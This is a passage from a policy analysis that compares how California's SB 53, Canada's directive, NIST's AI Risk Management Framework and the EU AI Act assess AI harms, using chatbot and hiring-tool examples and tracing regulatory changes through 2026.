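California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, instead requires assessments of catastrophic risk. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how they reduce that risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally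 every three months.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, so it covers only single incidents with mass casualties or enormous damage. The assessor starts with a capability and considers what a malicious user, or the model itself, could do with it. The assessor need not identify a particular group of victims, whereas a deployer in Europe must start by identifying one.

### A benefits chatbot under each system

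Suppose a public agency hires a vendor to build a chatbot for people applying for help with their rent, and the vendor uses a frontier model. Applicants describe their income and household, and the chatbot recommends approval or refusal to a caseworker, who decides. The table shows what each assessment would cover if its law applied.

| Assessment | Who answers | Main questions | Who sees the answers |
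|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | The agency | How does the chatbot reach a recommendation? What personal data does it use? How serious and how reversible is a wrong refusal? | The public |
| Article 27 | The agency | Which groups will the chatbot affect, and how might it harm them? Who oversees it? How can applicants complain? | The regulator, with a summary for the public |
| SB 53 | The model's developer, whoever its customers are | Could the model help someone make a weapon? Could it carry out a cyberattack or escape control? Are the safeguards adequate? | The public, in summary |

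Canada's directive would cover the chatbot even though a caseworker makes the final decision, because it includes systems that only support an official's decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

In Colorado nobody would have to write an assessment. The vendor would have to describe the chatbot's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data to whoever deployed it. The frontier developer would probably have no obligations unless it had marketed or licensed its model for such decisions. A chatbot that only gave information would be exempt if nobody intended it for decisions and its terms of use forbade that use. California's new rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's, do not cover public benefits, as Zweifel-Keegan's comparison shows.

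Both the agency's assessment and the developer's could miss some harms. For example, the chatbot might wrongly tell a student that students cannot claim, and she might give up before applying. The agency would have no refusal to count, so the harm would not appear in its records, though an imaginative assessor could foresee it.

A filter meant to block questions about chemical weapons might also stop a farm worker from explaining that he lost his job because of pesticide poisoning. The developer would judge the filter by the attacks it stopped, and the agency might not know the filter existed.

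A harm can also be spread too widely for either assessor to notice. If an update to the model raised wrongful refusals from 2 to 3 per cent of applications, an agency with 500 applications a year would wrongly refuse about 15 instead of 10, and could easily put the difference down to chance. Across 200 such agencies, another 1,000 households a year would wrongly lose help with their rent, which is still far from a catastrophe under SB 53.

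### What a single score would hide

The simplest way to combine the assessments would be to add catastrophic risk to Canada's questionnaire. Suppose the chatbot scores 80 out of 169, or 47 per cent, which is Level II. A new question about whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon, worth 4 points, would raise the score to 84 out of 173, or 49 per cent. The chatbot would stay at Level II, and the agency's duties would not change.

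To move the chatbot to Level IV, the question would have to be worth about 200 points, more than all the other risk questions together. But then a department's use of the same model for a trivial decision, originally scored at 20, would move from Level I to Level III. That use would need the department head's approval because of a danger the department did not create and cannot reduce.

Weighing both harms in one assessment fails because the weapons risk comes from the model itself, while the risk of wrongful refusals comes from how the agency uses it. Having a caseworker check every recommendation may prevent wrongful refusals, but it doesn't stop a stranger from misusing the model elsewhere. If 200 agencies each included the weapons risk in their scores, they would count the same danger 200 times.

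Expressing both harms in money would not solve this. If 1,000 households each wrongly lose $3,000 a year, the loss is $3 million. A 3 in 10,000 annual chance of a $10 billion disaster also has an expected cost of $3 million. Officials can check the household figure by reviewing a random sample of decisions. With 2,000 decisions and an error rate near 2 per cent, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. Nobody can check the chance of the disaster that way. If experts disagreed about that chance by a factor of 100 in either direction, the disaster's expected cost could be anywhere from $30,000 to $300 million, and the total would depend mostly on which expert the agency believed.

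Each camp would also object to the total on moral grounds. The ethics camp could argue that savings elsewhere do not cancel a person's right to benefits they qualify for. The safety camp could argue that an agency can repay a household later, whereas nobody can undo a mass-casualty attack.

Scores are still useful because they can trigger duties automatically, as Canada's can, while officials can file a written description and forget it. A legislature could keep this advantage by setting a separate threshold for each kind of harm. A high rate of wrongful refusals would oblige the agency to act, and a dangerous capability would oblige the developer to act, regardless of the other result.

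### A shared record of facts

The two kinds of assessor could still start from the same facts. Both need to know which version of the model is running, who can use it, what filters it has, the test results so far, and what has changed or gone wrong. They can record this without agreeing on which harm matters more. As with hiring tools, both would know to repeat their tests when the record shows an update.

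In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) made a similar proposal to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. A project team would first summarise the system's purpose, context, data and affected groups, then use the summary in a preliminary risk analysis to determine how much further work was needed. The team would then assess the harms together with affected people. It would also build an "assurance case", a structured argument that connects claims about the system to evidence. Frontier developers' safety arguments have much the same form. Leslie and colleagues designed the framework around human rights, so a safety group would have to add its own claims and tests.

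Getting the facts for an assessment is the harder problem. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) reports on research by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that consulted more than 60 companies about their impact assessments. Many organisations that used models built by others struggled to get the information they needed from the developers. Some developers kept it secret for commercial reasons, and others could not easily describe what was in their enormous training datasets. Sometimes the organisation's contact was a salesperson or lawyer who could not answer technical questions, or the organisation bought through a vendor that had never received the information.

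Several companies told the Forum that developers had begun to share more information, and some developers now publish "system cards" describing their models. A bank said its regulators expected it to question its suppliers, which gives it a reason to insist on answers. Berrick also found that organisations may scrutinise well-known suppliers less, which probably favours the largest frontier developers. The study doesn't count how many companies had trouble or consistently separate developers from deployers, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

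Governments can use their purchasing power to get some of this information. Canada's 2023 directive required departments buying proprietary software to secure the right to test it, and to let outsiders audit it, when this was needed for an investigation or court case. But a vendor that rents a frontier model cannot grant access it does not have, so the model's developer would also have to agree.

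Some facts would remain secret. Colorado's new act sensibly requires a developer that withholds information a deployer needs for its consumer notices to tell the deployer so. A shared record would show such a gap, and an assessor could treat it as a possible risk. Under Canada's scoring rule, the same missing answer could lower the system's score.

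## What happened to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

Colorado's abandoned act relied on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the federal guide described earlier. A company sued by the attorney general could have defended itself by showing that it followed the framework. NIST published the framework in January 2023, and both camps can find their concerns in it. Two years later a new government took office and objected to part of its contents, so the framework's later history is a useful test of whether this common ground can last.

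### A voluntary guide

NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary, "rights-preserving" and suitable for organisations of any size in any sector. The first part lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Such a system should work accurately and consistently, avoid endangering people, withstand attacks and failures, protect privacy, and be fair, which includes controlling harmful bias. People should also be able to find out who is accountable for it and understand how it reaches its results. The second part sets out the four functions. Govern covers the whole organisation at every stage, while map, measure and manage can apply to one system at a particular stage.

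NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, but says that if severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. This guidance covers both the present harms that concern AI ethics reformists and the catastrophic risks that concern AI safety reformists, though nobody can enforce it.

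NIST drafted the framework over 18 months with input from more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The agency held three workshops, invited comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and published the feedback.

### A biased hiring assistant under the four functions

Suppose an employer wants to use an assistant built on a language model to rank job applications, and the risk is that it ranks women lower.

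Under the govern function, the employer decides who is responsible before testing begins. NIST recommends documented roles, training for staff and partners, and executives who take responsibility for decisions about risk. Another category, Govern 3, prioritises "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in risk work. The idea is that a varied team is more likely to notice problems such as the assistant penalising career breaks.

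Under map, the team describes what the assistant is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. The framework distinguishes three kinds of bias, all of which could occur here. The employer may have hired few women in the past (systemic bias), the test data may include too few women to give a reliable result (statistical bias), and recruiters may trust the ranking more than they should (human bias).

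Under measure, the team tests for the effect. It could write 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's sex, such as a first name or a sports team. An unbiased assistant should prefer the man's version in about 500 pairs, with a standard deviation of about 16 (√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5)). A count of 560 would be almost four standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

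Under the manage function, the employer decides whether and on what conditions to use the assistant. It might remove names from applications and repeat the test. If the assistant now favours the man's version in 530 pairs, the bias has probably shrunk, but the team cannot be sure that any remains, because an unbiased assistant would produce a gap this large by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The employer could test more pairs, use the assistant only to schedule interviews, or drop it. If it goes ahead, the framework recommends continued monitoring, a way for applicants to appeal and a way to switch the system off.

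Another employer could complete all four of the framework's functions, record the 560 and start ranking applicants the next day, because NIST sets no maximum for bias. New York City's hiring law sets no minimum impact ratio either, but it requires employers to publish the result and hire an outside auditor, which the NIST framework does not.

### What each camp got

The clearest request from the safety camp came in 2022, when Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks (who directs the Center for AI Safety) and two colleagues published *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, their recommendations for NIST. They asked NIST to include catastrophic risks in the scope of risk and impact assessments, and to publish a later supplement on general-purpose AI. They also asked for guidance on identifying and reducing harm to human rights, which ethics groups could support too.

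The finished framework mentions catastrophic risks in its passage on when to stop developing and deploying an AI system, and NIST published a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. NIST might have done both without the paper, particularly the supplement, which President Biden had ordered in October 2023.

The ethics content is harder to trace to particular comments because NIST's own staff had already taken up the subject. The framework's description of three sources of bias comes from a long report on AI bias that they published in 2022. The ethics content also includes the fairness characteristic, Govern 3, attention to environmental effects, and repeated advice to consult the people a system affects. Ethics groups gained a lot of text, but they can't enforce any of it in court.

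The 2024 supplement, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), covers both camps' concerns. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, harmful bias, invasion of privacy and environmental damage. The list is alphabetical and does not rank the risks by severity. The profile then suggests just over 200 actions, each labelled with the risks it addresses. They include planning tests for weapons-related abilities before developing a highly capable model, and comparing a system's performance across demographic groups.

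The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), a biosecurity research centre, commented on the weapons category in June 2024. NIST called this category "CBRN Information" in the draft and "CBRN Information or Capabilities" in the final version. The new name also covers a model that might help someone design a pathogen without repeating any published fact. NIST may have had several reasons for the change.

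Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would probably call the profile compartmentalised coexistence. Each camp has its own entries, and few of the actions deal with conflicts between them, such as when a weapons filter blocks a legitimate question about pesticide poisoning.

### A consortium of more than 200 members

In February 2024 NIST's new AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, launched a consortium with more than 200 members. They included the leading developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as banks, universities and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO trade union federation. The Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research and FAR.AI were AI safety organizations. Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology, and Humane Intelligence were closer to ethics. Working groups covered subjects such as generative AI risk, red-teaming and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

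Few American bodies have had as many members from both camps as the consortium. But each member signed a research agreement with NIST rather than with the other members, so none had promised to defend another's interests. Companies also greatly outnumbered advocates. The consortium could give the two camps a reason to meet, but only as long as the government wanted their advice.

### The new government's instructions

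In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI and issued his own. The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the president's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

The government first changed its instructions to the consortium. Wired reported in March 2025 that a revised agreement for members had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST was looking for, and had asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The dropped terms came from both camps. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department dropped the word "safety" but kept much of the safety camp's subject, telling the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It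 gave the centre no comparable task on discrimination.

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 was more one-sided. It told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, which are mostly concerns of the ethics camp. It also included two things safety researchers had asked for. It told the renamed centre to evaluate frontier models for risks to national security, and it called for research into how models work internally and how people can control them.

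The instruction does not mention fairness or harmful bias. An editor who followed it literally would delete Govern 3 but could keep the fairness characteristic and the advice to measure bias. That edit would keep the hiring test with 1,000 pairs and remove the recommendation to have a varied team plan it. But an agency that wanted to please the White House could read "diversity, equity and inclusion" much more broadly. It is also unclear whether the instruction covers the Generative AI Profile, which has separate entries on environmental effects and false information.

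### What NIST had changed by December 2026

NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December 2026. In June, its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offered version 1.0 and described it as "being revised". Govern 3, perhaps the most obvious target, was still online in July. In August, thirteen months after the instruction, a NIST notice still described the new version as in progress.

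In January 2025, NIST's page (NIST, 2025) linked to a State Department guide on AI and human rights, written as a profile of the framework for governments, companies and civil society. The June 2026 version of the page appears not to mention the guide. The link may have been removed during routine editing, so its absence is only weak evidence that anyone meant to hide the guide.

The additions show the new priorities more clearly. In April 2026 NIST staff proposed a profile for critical infrastructure, meaning essential services such as power and water. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes systems that respond to cyberattacks, monitor plants and keep electricity networks stable, and it emphasises rigorous testing and designs that fail safely. Sheh and Stanley promise to address the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, which include fairness, but never mention fairness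 or bias. This may reflect the subject, since controlling a pump doesn't involve choosing between people, as hiring does. Some infrastructure decisions do raise questions of fairness, though. If a system decides which neighbourhoods lose power first in an emergency, someone should check whether it always picks the poorest. By the end of September, NIST's website still listed only the concept note.

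NIST had also released a preliminary draft of a profile on AI and cybersecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 also directed agencies to protect federal systems against threats that use AI and to work with companies on AI security.

Some of the new work could help both camps. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a workshop on how to handle AI incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It recommends more work on sharing information and on who is responsible for what. Incident tracking was one of Arnold and Toner's six shared measures, and it moved forward under a government that had little sympathy for either camp's language.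 But it moved forward as a branch of cybersecurity, and a system built for security teams may not easily handle a problem like a biased hiring tool.

NIST worked on other parts of the Action Plan while the framework revision remained unfinished. Different teams did the work, so this does not prove that anyone was stalling. Still, it is hard to credit an alliance for the survival of the ethics passages, since bureaucratic delay would explain it just as well.

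### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order does not change the statutory definition of AI or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or other historical documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition to Congress and say whether it should replace the current one.

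For now the order borrows its definition from the US Code, which, as published by GovInfo, defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. In federal documents, "superintelligence" now also covers software that sorts job applications, while the safety camp uses the term to mean a machine far more capable than people.

NIST said it was updating its communications to comply. By 30 September, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) page had its new title but still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under the old name. The change has therefore not yet affected the framework's recommendations, though it could complicate the state laws that refer to the framework by name.

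### Which camp's content survived

| Content or body | Camp most concerned | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, with harmful bias managed | Ethics | In version 1.0; not named in the instruction |
| Diversity and inclusion in risk work (Govern 3) | Ethics | In version 1.0, but due for removal |
| Misinformation and climate change | Mostly ethics | References due for removal |
| State Department human rights profile | Ethics | Apparently missing from NIST's page |
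| Evaluation of weapons and cyber risks | Safety | Still a federal priority |
| The former AI Safety Institute | Safety | Still open, but weakened |

The institute still worked on the safety camp's subjects, but it was weak. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

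Two former officials told the Associated Press the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Critics fear the White House could soften unwelcome findings to suit the industry, while others think being close to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

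The centre still publishes some work. On 24 November it requested comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what people can already do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). A published method is useful to outside auditors, but the public cannot learn from it whether a particular model is dangerous.

The Action Plan resembles the one-sided settlement described at the start, in which one camp gets what it wants and the other loses, except that the government did not need the safety groups' consent. It issued an instruction, so a safety group that objected could have shown solidarity but had no deal to refuse. It is unclear whether safety groups objected to the removal of the ethics passages. Silence would be hard to interpret, because a group might have agreed with the instruction, thought it unimportant, or complained in private.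 That same month, safety and ethics groups had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, but the moratorium threatened both of them directly, so a public defence of Govern 3 by the Center for AI Safety would have been much better evidence of an alliance.

### Whether state laws preserve the framework

States can give a voluntary federal document legal effect and so help it survive a hostile federal administration. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. A 2025 Montana law tells organisations that let AI control critical infrastructure to consider the main framework, or a comparable one, when they write a risk policy. Companies in these states therefore have a practical reason to keep using NIST's work, whatever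 the White House thinks of it. Research on policy feedback suggests that some of them would object if NIST withdrew it.

But the support can disappear, as it did in Colorado. Colorado's reference to the framework was more ambitious than either of these because it covered discrimination in hiring, lending and other important decisions. Federal pre-emption could remove other references. The remaining references also protect the two camps' concerns unequally. Montana's law concerns infrastructure. Texas prohibits some discrimination by AI, but a plaintiff must show intent, so the 560 results out of 1,000 would not be enough to prove a violation.

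Texas's law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile and Montana's to the "latest version" of the framework. If NIST deleted its advice on bias, a Texas company could qualify for the defence by following the shortened text. These laws therefore give the framework authority whatever it contains, and a federal deletion would take effect in state law without a vote by any state legislator. If NIST called its next version the "SI Risk Management Framework", a company might argue that version 1.0 was still the latest framework with the name used in the statute, although a court would more likely treat the new one as its successor.

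A legislature that wanted to keep the ethics content could cite version 1.0 by its date, January 2023. Later federal revisions would then not affect the law, but the law would also miss any improvements, including those that safety groups might want as models become more capable.

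## The EU AI Act: conformity assessment, standards and delay

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding, unlike NIST's voluntary framework, which one administration can order revised. Changing the Act takes a vote of the European Parliament and the member states. It covers both camps' subjects, with one chapter on high-risk uses such as hiring and another on the most capable general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU amended the Act, postponing the rules on high-risk uses but not those on general-purpose models, which makes it a good test of whether a shared law gives the camps a shared interest.

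### A CV-screening tool under the Act

A vendor selling software that reads CVs, scores applicants and shows recruiters the five best must first classify it under the Act. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives a similar tool, which ranks the "top 5 candidates", as an example of a high-risk system. The tool is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because its ranking is a main input to their decision. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines confirm that adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification.

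Software that only schedules interviews, or checks a professional licence against an official register, is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that helps candidates improve their own CVs falls outside the category altogether. A vendor that relies on an exemption must record its reasoning and register the product in an EU database. This is an improvement on New York, where an employer that decides the hiring law does not cover its software leaves no public record.

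The CV tool has no exemption, so it must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The vendor has to manage risks throughout the tool's life, examine the training and test data for bias, write technical documentation and make the tool keep logs. The vendor must also give employers instructions and let a person oversee the results. The tool must be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product.

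To look for bias, the vendor could run the test described earlier, with 1,000 pairs of invented applications. It could use data on real applicants' ethnic origin only if synthetic or anonymised data were inadequate, and it would have to restrict access to the real data and delete it after correcting the bias. But the Act sets no maximum for bias. A vendor whose tool preferred the man's application in 560 pairs would have to try to reduce the difference, then decide for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

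The vendor also carries out the conformity assessment. Under Annex VI, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, it checks its own quality management system and uses its own documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements. It also verifies that the design process and the plan for later monitoring match that documentation. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool, without anyone outside the company having to examine it first.

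Outsiders become involved after the tool is sold, when the vendor must monitor its performance and report serious incidents, including breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. The vendor must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but if a tool keeps learning, changes planned and documented at the start do not require a new assessment. Rejected applicants can complain to the market surveillance authority and ask for an explanation of the decision. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the maximum fine for most breaches as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

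The CE mark on a hiring tool is therefore the vendor's own statement, backed by the threat of inspection. New York has barely enforced its requirement for an outside auditor. The EU does not require one, but it gives inspectors real powers. Whether the EU's approach protects applicants better will depend mostly on how often inspectors use those powers, which they cannot do for hiring tools until December 2027.

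### When an outsider has to check

In seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III, the provider always assesses itself. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition. If the provider of a biometric system has fully applied harmonised standards, it can choose between self-assessment and a notified body. It must use a notified body if the standards do not exist or if it has applied only part of them. If the European Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the provider must use a notified body for the restricted part. The Commission can adopt "common specifications" where standards are missing. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

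Finishing the standards will reduce outside scrutiny. Until they are complete, a face-recognition company would need a notified body to assess its product, but after that a company that follows the standards could approve its own. Campaigners who want independent checks on face recognition therefore have strong reason to want the law in force, but much less reason to want the standards finished quickly.

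Physical products follow a different route. A medical device that contains AI, for example, goes through the procedure in medical-device law, which often already involves a notified body. Under the 2026 amendments, adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body.

Article 43 also lets the Commission extend outside checks to the other seven areas, including hiring. It must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. It would probably also have to expand the official list of systems that notified bodies can be designated to assess, because biometrics is the only Annex III area on it. Ethics reformists could make this a specific demand without needing a majority for a new law. Safety groups could support it without giving up much, although it would do nothing about frontier models.

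### How a technical standard acquires legal force

The Act sets general requirements for vendors, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and harmonised standards are supposed to explain what these mean in practice. The Commission requests the standards from two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. It then reviews the standards and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal.

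From then on, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, as the European Commission explains in its request. The presumption can be rebutted, but an authority that suspects the CV tool of discriminating would have to show that following the standard was not enough. A vendor can prove compliance without following the standards, though this is likely to be slower and riskier.

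The standards are more than a year late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The rest were still in development on 21 October.

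EN 18286 covers quality management. *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from Estonia's standards body EVS, presents it as part of a wider set still to come. A vendor can now follow an official standard on how to organise its testing, but no harmonised standard covers how to test for bias or what to do about a result of 560.

### Who sits on the committee

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up for AI, drafts the standards. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, which send experts and cast the votes. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, reported that more than half of the committee members it had identified came from companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten from civil society. This does not prove that companies control the drafting, since they compete with each other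 and the national bodies look for consensus. But most advocacy groups have nobody to send to years of technical meetings, which companies' standards specialists attend as part of their job.

Members of the public, including civil society groups, can comment on a draft standard through their national standards body. According to DIN (2026), the German enquiry on EN 18286 ran until 20 April 2026, less than three months before the standard was adopted. That was too late for anyone who wanted a fundamentally different approach.

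European organisations that represent consumers, workers and other groups can also take part in the committee's work, but without a vote. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ANEC belongs to neither the ethics nor the safety camp, and its participation shows that a persistent outsider can join the work, though not how much of the text ANEC changed.

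The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive this process is. The Commission replied that its role is to request the standards and review them when they are finished. The committee therefore makes most of the choices between those two steps.

### Why engineers' standards can decide questions of rights

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised the main objection in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. They expected much of the real rule-making to happen in standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights and are not accountable to voters. This may matter more for a hiring tool than for a kettle, because people disagree about what makes a hiring tool fair, while nearly everyone agrees that a kettle should not give people electric shocks.

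Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women qualify under the employer's criteria. A tool that applied those criteria perfectly would advance 500 men and 300 women, so its impact ratio would be 0.6. A tool that advanced 400 of each would have a perfect ratio of 1, but it would reject at least 100 qualified men and advance at least 100 unqualified women.

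A standard that measured error rates would favour the first tool, and one that measured selection rates would favour the second. The right choice depends partly on whether the employer's criteria are fair. If they penalise career breaks, for example, a tool that applies them without error reproduces a bias. Under EU equality law, a court would ask whether the criterion served a legitimate aim and whether the employer needed it. The answer depends on the particular job, so a committee cannot decide it in advance for every employer in Europe.

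Defenders of standards reasonably reply that someone has to turn "appropriate" into a test, and that if the committee doesn't, each vendor will choose the measure that makes its product look best. A good standard could require vendors to report several measures and justify their choice, leaving the legal question to courts. This would avoid the worst of the problem but leave the Act with much the same weakness as NIST's framework. The presumption of conformity would make that weakness more serious, because the vendor of a biased tool could cite the standard in its defence.

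### A separate track for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, are in a different chapter and have applied since August 2025. All developers must document these models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

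There are no harmonised standards for these models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Developers can instead follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission treats the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but the Code gives no presumption of conformity. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

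Independent chairs led the drafting of the Code, which involved roughly 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society. Safety researchers played a prominent part. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risk, chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI helped lead the group on companies' internal governance.

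The safety and security chapter generally requires developers to let independent outside evaluators test their models, with exceptions such as when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. A frontier model may therefore get more independent scrutiny than a hiring tool.

### How the drafts ranked the risks

The Act's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Drafts of the Code differed on which of these every developer must assess.

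| Version | Risks every developer had to assess | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | On the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; manipulation | On a second list, for developers to consider |
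| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | No automatic place, but developers must look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights |

Under the final version of the Code, a developer must consider whether its model might threaten fundamental rights, but it can decide for itself whether any such threat is a systemic risk. The Code already classifies the risks from weapons and loss of control as systemic.

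The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) objected that the third draft of the Code made it optional to assess most risks to rights. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that a code should not narrow what legislators had agreed. After the final version appeared, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit closer to the safety camp, complained that industry lobbying had weakened it. Both sides criticised the Code as too lenient, but a concession to one would not have resolved the other's complaint. CDT and the parliamentarians objected to which harms counted, while The Future Society objected to how strictly companies had to deal with the harms already listed.

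The ranking is defensible. Discrimination usually depends on how an organisation uses a model, as with the benefits chatbot discussed earlier, and the chapter on high-risk systems covers such uses. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know who is using it to sort CVs.

But some biases are easier to find in the model than in the products built on it. Suppose a frontier model prefers the man's application in 51.5 per cent of otherwise identical pairs. A vendor that tested 1,000 pairs would expect the model to prefer the man in about 515, less than one standard deviation from an even split, and would reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. A developer that tested 100,000 pairs would expect about 51,500, more than nine standard deviations away. If hundreds of hiring tools used the model, the developer might be the only company able to notice a bias that affected millions of applications.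 This is a strong argument for keeping discrimination on the main list, and it uses the safety camp's own reasoning about faults that spread from one model to many products.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to a Commission decision that standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in case the decision never came. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states dropped this mechanism in a deal reached on 7 May 2026. They kept the final deadlines as fixed dates, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains.

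| Rules for | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems, such as CV tools | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |

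The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. The regulation, dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, just before the original deadline for hiring tools. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gives two reasons for the postponement: the standards meant to help companies obey the law were late, and national authorities were appointed slowly. Because the new dates are fixed, a committee that misses another deadline no longer delays the law automatically, but legislators could still vote for another postponement if the standards aren't ready in 2027.

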